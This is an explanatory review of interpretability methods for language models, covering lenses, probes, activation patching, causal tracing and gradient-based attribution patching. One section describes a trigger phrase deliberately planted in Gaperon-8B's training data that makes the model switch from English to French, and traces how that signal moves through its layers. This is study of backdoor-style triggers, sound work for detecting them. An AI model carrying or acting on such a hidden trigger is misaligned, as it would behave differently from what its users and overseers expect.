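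These examples are good evidence that early states contain more than the J-lens shows. They don't establish that the model is already working on the question in layer 2, because "Japan" may be associated with "sushi" regardless of the question. The altered gradient also no longer measures the true effect of a small change, which was the justification for the J-lens. Blank and colleagues therefore tested the directions by removing them. On 30 two-step questions, deleting the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy much more than deleting the J-lens direction in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller models when the deletion was limited to the first half of the layers.

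Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. The J-lens weights all positions equally, even though some contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the states at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor, but they ask readers to treat the update like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

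### Depth as a dynamical system

A lens translates one state at a time. Researchers can also study how the states move, without translating them. Because each layer adds something to the state it receives, it resembles one time step in a simulation of a moving object. The layer number plays the part of time, and the successive states form a trajectory. (Some work applies the idea to the other axis. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, model how states change from token to token within one layer, and use the result to rank input tokens.)

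Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, reduced each layer's states to two numbers per document. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the document's average state and the average over the other documents, and let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the variances of the document's own states along perpendicular, uncorrelated directions. Then

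$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}} \quad \text{and} \quad d = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The first number, $u$, measures how easy it is to tell which document a state belongs to. The second, $d$, is an effective dimension, which counts the directions in which the states vary. Equal variances in two directions give $d = 2$, while variances of 3 and 1 give $d = 4^2 / (3^2 + 1^2) = 1.6$.

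Song and colleagues tracked the hidden states of 96 long documents through eight trained models from five families. In all eight, the states reached the same small region about a tenth of the way through the model and stayed there, with $u$ near 1.1 and an effective dimension of about 117, although the hidden states have between 1,536 and 5,120 coordinates. The researchers also made 156 untrained networks by filling the blocks with random weights. Depending on the scale of these weights, the states in most of these networks drifted either towards collapse, where a document's states vary in few directions, or towards noise, where documents become hard to tell apart.

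Some untrained networks passed through the same region and then left it, so the two numbers at one layer don't determine what happens next. Song and colleagues modelled each step $v$ as depending on the current position $x$, the previous step and random fluctuation $\eta$:

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + F(x_t) + \eta_t$$

Here $t$ is the layer number. In trained models $\alpha$ was about zero, and the average force $F$ pulled trajectories back towards the region from every direction. In untrained networks $\alpha$ was 0.29, and along one direction the force pushed trajectories away.

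This shows that training leads quite different models to behave similarly at a large scale. That similarity can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, because two models may occupy the same point and still give different answers when asked for the capital of France.

More detailed trajectories also omit information. The paper on reasoning errors compares two methods of picking the right answer to multiple-choice science questions from a model's internals. A method trained only on the differences between successive states was right on 62.2% of questions, while a linear probe on a single middle-layer state was right on 68.6%. Subtracting one state from the next removes whatever stayed the same, including context needed to interpret the change. The paper concludes that motion between states alone "under-determines the computation". Adding limited information about the states themselves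 improved accuracy on unseen reasoning benchmarks by up to 12%.

But even the complete states for a prompt can fit more than one computation, because they show what each layer added but not where it came from. In Network A, with both inputs equal to 1, a head copies $x_1$ to the last position, whose state goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then, after doubling, to (2, 1). Suppose another network has no such head, and its first MLP block adds the second coordinate to the first. The first and last positions go through the same states as in Network A, and both networks output 3. Only a change of input separates them. With $x_1 = 5$, Network A outputs 11 and the other network still outputs 3.

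### Readable but unused

Information that a lens or probe finds may play no part in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages that didn't name the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often whatever the task. When the model had to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it had to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect, and the model kept writing fluent Spanish.

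The model may still have a piece of information that doesn't appear in the readings. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied the problem in a setting where they could write down the expected steps. They trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, with $D$ giving the digit's position:

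$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, which is also the answer. The models were 99.83% accurate on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

The formula suggests that a model computes $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, and then the digit. At the position of the token for $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A linear model that saw only $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the model calculates the quotient at this position and sends it to the positions that produce the answer.

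To check, Darade and Thorat ran a second prompt and replaced what the answer positions read from the $D$ position with what they would have read there in the second run. If the quotient travelled along this route, a second prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer:

| What differed in the second prompt | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
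| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The route carried the requested digit position and nothing that depended on $N$ or $B$. The timing didn't match the probe results either. Blocking these reads in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, although the quotient was still highly decodable in later layers.

Probes on untrained copies of the networks also recovered the intermediate quantities, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Part of what a probe recovers can therefore come from the architecture and the way the numbers enter it. Darade and Thorat suggest another possible cause. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation useful at the answer positions may also run elsewhere as a by-product.

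Their claim covers only the routes they tested in small networks trained on one artificial task. They did not analyze the calculation at the answer positions, where $N$, $B$ and $D$ arrive mostly by separate routes, and the model may still do structured arithmetic there.

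## Activation patching

Researchers have to change a hidden state to learn whether the model depends on what a lens or probe detects in it. Darade and Thorat did this by replacing what the answer positions read. Activation patching is the standard way to make such a change.

### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

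1. In the clean run, the model processes the first prompt, and the researcher stores its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second prompt, and its answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the second prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one value with the stored one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

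The overwritten value can be a whole hidden state, the output of one attention head or MLP block, or a single neuron. Repeating the third run for each head or layer gives a map of where the answer can be restored. If $m$ is a measure of the output, usually the logit difference between the two answers, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

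Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75%.

This test separates Networks A and B, which compute $2x_1 + x_2$ in different orders and get the same token scores. Let the clean input be $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, with output 3, and the corrupted input $x_1 = 0$, with output 1. In Network A, the last position has already received $x_1$ after layer 1. If we replace its state with the one from the corrupted run, layer 2 has nothing to double and the output falls to 1. In Network B, the head has not yet copied $x_1$, so the last position has the same state in both runs and the replacement changes nothing. At the first position, the results are the other way round:

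| State replaced after layer 1 | Network | Corrupted state put into the clean run | Clean state put into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | A | 3 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
| Last position | B | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| First position | A | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| First position | B | 3 → 1 | 1 → 3 |

Replacing whole states does not distinguish Network A from Network C, which doubles $x_1$ while copying it. Both output 1 when the last position's state comes from the corrupted run. But if only the output of the MLP block in layer 2 comes from the corrupted run, Network A's output drops to 2 while Network C's stays at 3.

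A patch can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of two prompts about which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that only establishes that the answer is a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. The second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. If the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a second prompt about the Louvre tests how the model handles the landmark, while an Italian version of the sentence tests where it represents the language.

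### Sufficient and necessary states

Putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose a behaviour depends on two attention heads that work side by side:

| | Restore one head's clean output | Insert one head's corrupted output |
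|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs both heads | no recovery | behaviour breaks |
| Either head is enough | full recovery | no change |

Someone who only restores clean values would miss both heads in the first case, and someone who only inserts corrupted values would miss both in the second.

Full recovery is also easy to overinterpret, because restoring a late state can recover the answer completely even when earlier layers did most of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. Inserting corrupted values shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Restoring clean values one at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the result of everything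 before it.

### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known early use of patching in language models is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time.

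Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. The effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token was a new finding. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

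In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues froze the outputs of the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so its effect had passed through the MLP blocks above it. Freezing attention had no comparable effect. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also developed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such block to replace a fact with a new one.

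Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the strength of the tracing effect did not predict where editing succeeds. ROME's good results may therefore not confirm the location, though they seemed to. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each fact at several layers, and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

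Part of the reason is that the average editing score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four variants of the task. In the variant most like causal tracing, where the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noisy subject, tracing results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. A new fact can override an old one from a layer where the old one is not stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence about where the model stored the old fact. The traced states may still have mattered for recall.

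### Corruption, metric and window

Zhang and Nanda repeated several patching experiments with different settings. In 145 pairs of factual prompts, they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise to it. The clear peak that noise had produced around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL no longer stood out. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they patched together.

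The metric also mattered. They added up the effects of patching MLP outputs at the subject's last token and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio, measured by probability | Ratio, measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When patching uses noise as the corruption method and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens of the subject matter more than the last one, while the other three combinations of method and metric show the opposite.

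Zhang and Nanda investigated why noise gives different results in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found heads that attend to the right name and copy it. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave the right name 58% of their attention. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads switched to the other name. When the researchers used noise instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered 104% of the logit difference after the name swap, but only 49% after noise. So noise removes the information and also seems to disrupt the mechanism that would have used it.

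Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. In the run with the swapped name, the correct name's probability is already only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it went undetected, although it was detectable with the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, but warn that it can rise when a patch merely damages the model. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so anything that makes the model less certain raises the difference. They recommend checking the two logits separately.

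Even the choice of which names to corrupt affected which heads Zhang and Nanda found. They found one of the three main name-copying heads when they corrupted the second "John", but all three with almost every combination of settings when they corrupted the two earlier names.

### The route of a trigger through 32 layers

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) follows a signal through a much larger model, Gaperon-8B. The model's developers had planted a harmless trigger in its training data, a sequence of three Latin words (nine tokens) that makes the model switch from English to French. The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, restored values from the original run, and measured how much of the logit difference between common French and English tokens recovered. Most experiments used 100 prompts.

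Restoring all nine trigger positions recovered almost 100% from the first layer on. Restoring only the last position recovered little in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5, so attention heads had begun to gather information about the trigger at that position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the recovery, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%.

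The state at the last position carried the signal through most of the remaining layers without any MLP block adding to it. Linear probes trained to tell French from English classified these states as English in layers 17 to 26, yet replacing the state with a corrupted one stopped the switch to French. The MLP block in the last layer then turned the signal into French logits, with a recovery of 62%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. The evidence for this is weaker, since they found no stable direction for French in most of these layers. The failure of the probes is much clearer. It is the reverse of the problem that Darade and Thorat found, because here the model uses something that the probes cannot detect.

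Corrupting the state at the last position stopped the switch at every layer, which Kulumba and colleagues take as evidence that the whole signal passes through that position. Part of this result was certain in advance, because the model reads its prediction from that position, which also holds the last token of the trigger. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions together from layer 28 on was a more informative test, and it had almost no effect.

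Noise also disrupted the model's output here, producing repeated characters, code fragments or similar output instead of English in 6 of 10 test cases. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with common words such as "the" and "of". At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery differed between the two methods by no more than about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with common words. The noise result was lower because later heads still had to read the other trigger positions, which noise had made unusable. Someone who used only noise would have wrongly concluded that almost nothing had reached the last position by layer 3.

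### Switching off attention from a chosen depth

Patching one layer at a time shows where a signal is. It doesn't show how long the model needs to keep moving information between positions. To study this, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, set the output of attention to zero from layer $k$ to the end of Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers. They left attention on at the last position and kept all MLP blocks running. If a token's prediction no longer changes when attention stops at layer $k$ or later, it has settled by then. With $D(t, k)$ for the change in the prediction at token $t$ and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change that counts as none, the settling depth is

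$$k^*(t) = \min\{k : D(t, k') \le \varepsilon \ \text{for all}\ k' \ge k\}$$

The prompt was "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". At each token the model predicts the next one, and entropy measures how uncertain that prediction is. The table lists how far the entropy moved from its normal value, which was 2.07 at "recognition" and 4.66 at "symbolic":

| Attention off from layer | Change at "recognition" | Change at "symbolic" |
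|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 18 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 23 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The changes tend to shrink with depth, but they go up and down on the way. Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that tokens settle at different rates, though they did not fix a value for $\varepsilon$ or calculate any settling depth. With $\varepsilon = 1$, their figures put the settling depth at layer 10 for "recognition" and layer 17 for "symbolic". With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it is layer 18 for both. The result can also depend on the measure. With attention off from layer 11, the gap between the two highest logits at "symbolic" changed by only 0.04, while the entropy changed by 2.30.

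In a second experiment, they switched off either attention or the MLP blocks at all positions, and recorded the new rank of the token that the model would normally have put first. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", the results were:

| Switched off from layer | Rank without attention | Rank without MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
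| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

Nishikawa and colleagues propose that attention first steers the model towards an output, and that the MLP blocks then refine it in later layers. The ranks don't support the claim about the MLP blocks, because losing them does clearly more harm than losing attention only in the early layers. The entropy results fit better, since switching off the MLP blocks from layer 12 changed the entropy by 5.03, while switching off attention changed it by 0.56. The study is exploratory, with one small model and detailed results for two prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that zeroing a block's output for many layers in a row can produce states that the model never reaches on its own.

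### Unnatural states and backup components

Every patch creates a combination of values that the model did not produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases from pernicious ones. It focuses especially on hidden pathways, which are units, directions or small circuits that are inactive on natural inputs but become active and change the output under an intervention. The patched model then gives the expected answer by a route that the unpatched model doesn't use.

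The usual remedy is to take all values from real prompts that differ as little as possible. Zeroing a component removes everything it does, including things unrelated to the question, whereas substituting a value from a similar prompt mainly changes the property of interest. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise wherever a suitable replacement exists. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The mid-layer MLP blocks in Gaperon-8B had recoveries between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative values to the mismatch between one clean output and a corrupted context, and don't take them as evidence that the blocks work against French.

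A different failure occurs when later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. In GPT-2 small, when a head that copies the right name is removed, backup heads that otherwise contribute little copy it instead. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that the compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 3 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.9.

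A later component can completely hide the effect of an earlier one. In the cancelling network, the head in layer 1 copies $x_1$ to the last position and the MLP block in layer 2 subtracts it again. With both inputs at 1, the output is 1. Replacing the head's output with its value for $x_1 = 0$ leaves the output at 1, because the MLP block then has nothing to subtract. If we also hold the MLP block at its normal output of −1, the output falls to 0, which reveals the head's contribution. Path patching applies the same idea to chosen connections in real models.

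Backup heads resemble the case where either of two heads is enough, so restoring clean values can identify heads that inserting corrupted values misses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states. Agreement among these tests is better evidence than high recovery in any one of them.

### Effects that do not add up

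Each component's recovery is measured in a separate experiment, so the recoveries are not shares of a total and need not add up to 100%. Subtracting their sum from 100% therefore has no clear meaning. Kulumba and colleagues added the 62% for the last MLP block to the 22% for the attention block in layer 17, and attributed the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But the MLP blocks in layers 5 to 30 each had a recovery of −5% or lower, which adds up to −130% or lower.

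The cancelling network is a small example of this. Replacing only the head's output doesn't change the network's output. Replacing only the MLP block's output with 0, its value from the run with $x_1 = 0$, raises the network's output from 1 to 2. Replacing both leaves it at 1. The separate effects add up to 1, but the joint effect is 0.

The results of causal tracing are harder to interpret because Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding the effects. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint patch peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, and the peak for single layers was fairly weak. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or the joint patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise get through. Zhang and Nanda advise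 starting with single layers and treating the result for a window as a property of the whole window.

The total effect of patching is certain in one case, when two prompts have the same length and the states at every position after one layer are replaced with those from the other prompt. The rest of the model then receives exactly what it would have received from the other prompt, so the output must match the other prompt's. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) illustrates this with two versions of a film review that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching all of layer 2 in a small Qwen model produced the full change, and patching the position of either word alone moved the answer about half as far.

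### Patching part of a state

A hidden state represents many things at once, so replacing all of it is a blunt test of any one of them. Researchers therefore often patch a single direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, $h$ the state in the current run and $h'$ the state in the other run, the patched state is

$$h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\, v$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction such that replacing the component along it changes the output in the desired way.

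*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a very small network to show how such a direction can mislead. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output therefore equals $x$, and all of it comes from the third coordinate. The first coordinate also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

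We now patch from $x = 3$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The states are $(3, 0, 3)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, and the formula gives the patched state $(2, 1, 1)$. The output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as for an input of 3. But the third coordinate, which normally carries the input, hasn't changed. Instead, the difference in the first coordinate made the second nonzero, which activated a pathway that was dormant in both original states.

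Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP block to carry the order of the two names in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP block, which contains the direction, increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the model really used the direction, removing an inert part should not have weakened the effect. In a similar check on a direction they trained in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

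Researchers disagree about whether to call this an "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also rules out intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the faithful one, so the distinction there depends on the choice of coordinates. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix values from different components. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains a direction that the model uses for the message.

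Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid the argument about definitions by comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole state, which requires no training. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching along $v$ has the effect $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta)$. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

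The small network is linear, so the rule is exact there. Between inputs 1 and 3, $\Delta = (2, 0, 2)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$, and the whole state has an effect of 2. The misleading direction also has an effect of 2, the third coordinate has another 2, and the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, has −2. The largest effect of any single direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + |w|\,|\Delta|\big) \approx 4.16$$

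which would move the output from 1 to 5.16, far beyond the 3 that the other input produces. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will select this direction.

In the Qwen model with the film reviews, a direction trained this way, located just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire prompt did. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole prompt, and came close to it across fourteen models. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole state alongside that of any learned part. This would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2 small as misleading, since the whole block had almost no effect, but not the misleading direction in the small network, whose effect equals that of the whole state.

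For cases like that, a test has to measure the pathway itself. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models and so knew which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, yet on a task about gender they dominated 81–100% of the successful patches that DAS found. Liu's test for these wrong-mechanism successes checks for unusual activity after the patch and needs no labels. When the pathway showed up in individual units, the test ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more unusual than a genuine one 82–100% of the time, depending on the model. The experiment doesn't measure how common such pathways are naturally, but it shows that training a patch for a larger effect will find one if it exists.

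## Faster gradient estimates of patching effects

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. Testing each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs in GPT-2 XL. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion MLP neurons to test across all positions of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers who want that much detail estimate the effects from gradients, then run exact patches only on the components that look important.

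### Gradient times input inside the network

The shortcut is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. It treats the model as a linear function in the neighbourhood of the corrupted run. If $a$ is a component's activation (the values it outputs) and $m$ is the metric, usually a logit difference, then

$$\text{effect of the patch} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

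with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations of all components, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about four, however many components there are. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, Nanda put the speed-up at about 30,000 times.

The estimate is exact for the toy networks because they are linear. After layer 1 in Network A, the last position's state is (1, 1) in the clean run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (2, 1). The dot product of the difference between the states, (1, 0), and the gradient is 2, which matches the rise from 1 to 3 under an exact patch. In Network B, the two runs have the same state at that position, so the estimate is also correctly 0.

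This has the same form as gradient times input, measured from a baseline. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call the two formulas "essentially identical". Input attribution applies the formula to token embeddings, often with zero as the baseline. Attribution patching applies it to internal components and takes the baseline from a second prompt. The score therefore estimates the effect of one particular intervention, and researchers can check the estimate by running the patch.

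The estimates for the heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the whole attention block, but estimates from different layers don't add up this way, because part of an earlier head's effect passes through later heads.

### Where the straight line goes wrong

Saturation affects attribution patching as it does gradient times input. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ again shows the problem when the hidden value is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. The output actually changes by 1, but the estimate is 2 using the slope in the corrupted run and 0 using the slope in the clean run.

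Nanda tried the method on GPT-2 small with the sentences about John and Mary. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, but bad for whole hidden states and for the first MLP block. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing a whole hidden state is a large one. The first MLP block seems to act as an extension of the embedding, and there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between the embeddings of two different words.

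Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, which should then be tested more rigorously. False negatives matter most in this role, because exact patching soon reveals inflated scores, but components with scores near zero don't get tested.

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives. One is the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. Suppose a head reads from two positions with values 1 and 0 and attention scores 6 and 0. The first position gets a weight of 0.998, so the head outputs 0.998. Patching in the first position's key from the other prompt would lower its score to −6 and the output to 0.002. But the softmax is almost flat at a score of 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is $-12 \times 0.0025 = -0.03$, while the true change is −0.995.

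Their repair computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In this example, the resulting estimate is −0.995. Applying the repair to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component changes the output by 10 directly and by −9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore run one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP\*.

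In the cancelling network, where a head copies $x_1$ and a later MLP block subtracts it, the second repair gives the head a score of 1. An exact patch of the head has no effect, so the score is a false positive by that standard, but it reveals a contribution that exact patching misses.

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by using each one to rank components in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They then ran exact patches in that order and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in groups, and AtP\* found important components that the plain version had ranked far too low. The second repair helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They tested only how well the methods ranked components,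 not how accurately they estimated the size of each effect. They suggest ordinary patching for whole layers.

The AtP\* paper also describes a way to check for effects that AtP\* still misses. The researcher patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect among the components the researcher hasn't patched individually.

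### Scoring connections

A head's output can reach every later component but may matter to only one. Researchers can patch a single connection, called an edge, by changing what component $v$ receives from component $u$ while leaving $u$'s output unchanged everywhere else. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the components are heads and MLP blocks.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all edges at once using edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from $u$ to $v$, EAP multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. They compared it with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges by exact patching and removes the unimportant ones. On two of three tasks, EAP agreed better with the circuits researchers had earlier worked out by hand. On the third, one version of ACDC did better.

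But on the one task where Syed and colleagues compared the individual estimates with exact patches, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large. So a rough estimate can be good enough to sort edges, at least when the result is checked against a circuit found by people, which may itself contain mistakes.

EAP also fails completely with one popular metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the normal ones. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero.

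Hanna and colleagues borrowed integrated gradients to fix this. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $n$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\bigg|_{\text{blend } k/n}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the input of $v$, and $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed. Five blends were enough in practice.

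They judged the scores by faithfulness, which is how much of GPT-2 small's behaviour remained when they kept the selected edges and replaced all the others with values from the corrupted prompt. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's selection failed entirely until it contained 1,000 edges. The task needs the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, and EAP, unlike the other methods, had not given that edge a high score. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. But on the sentences about John and Mary, both levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while edges chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

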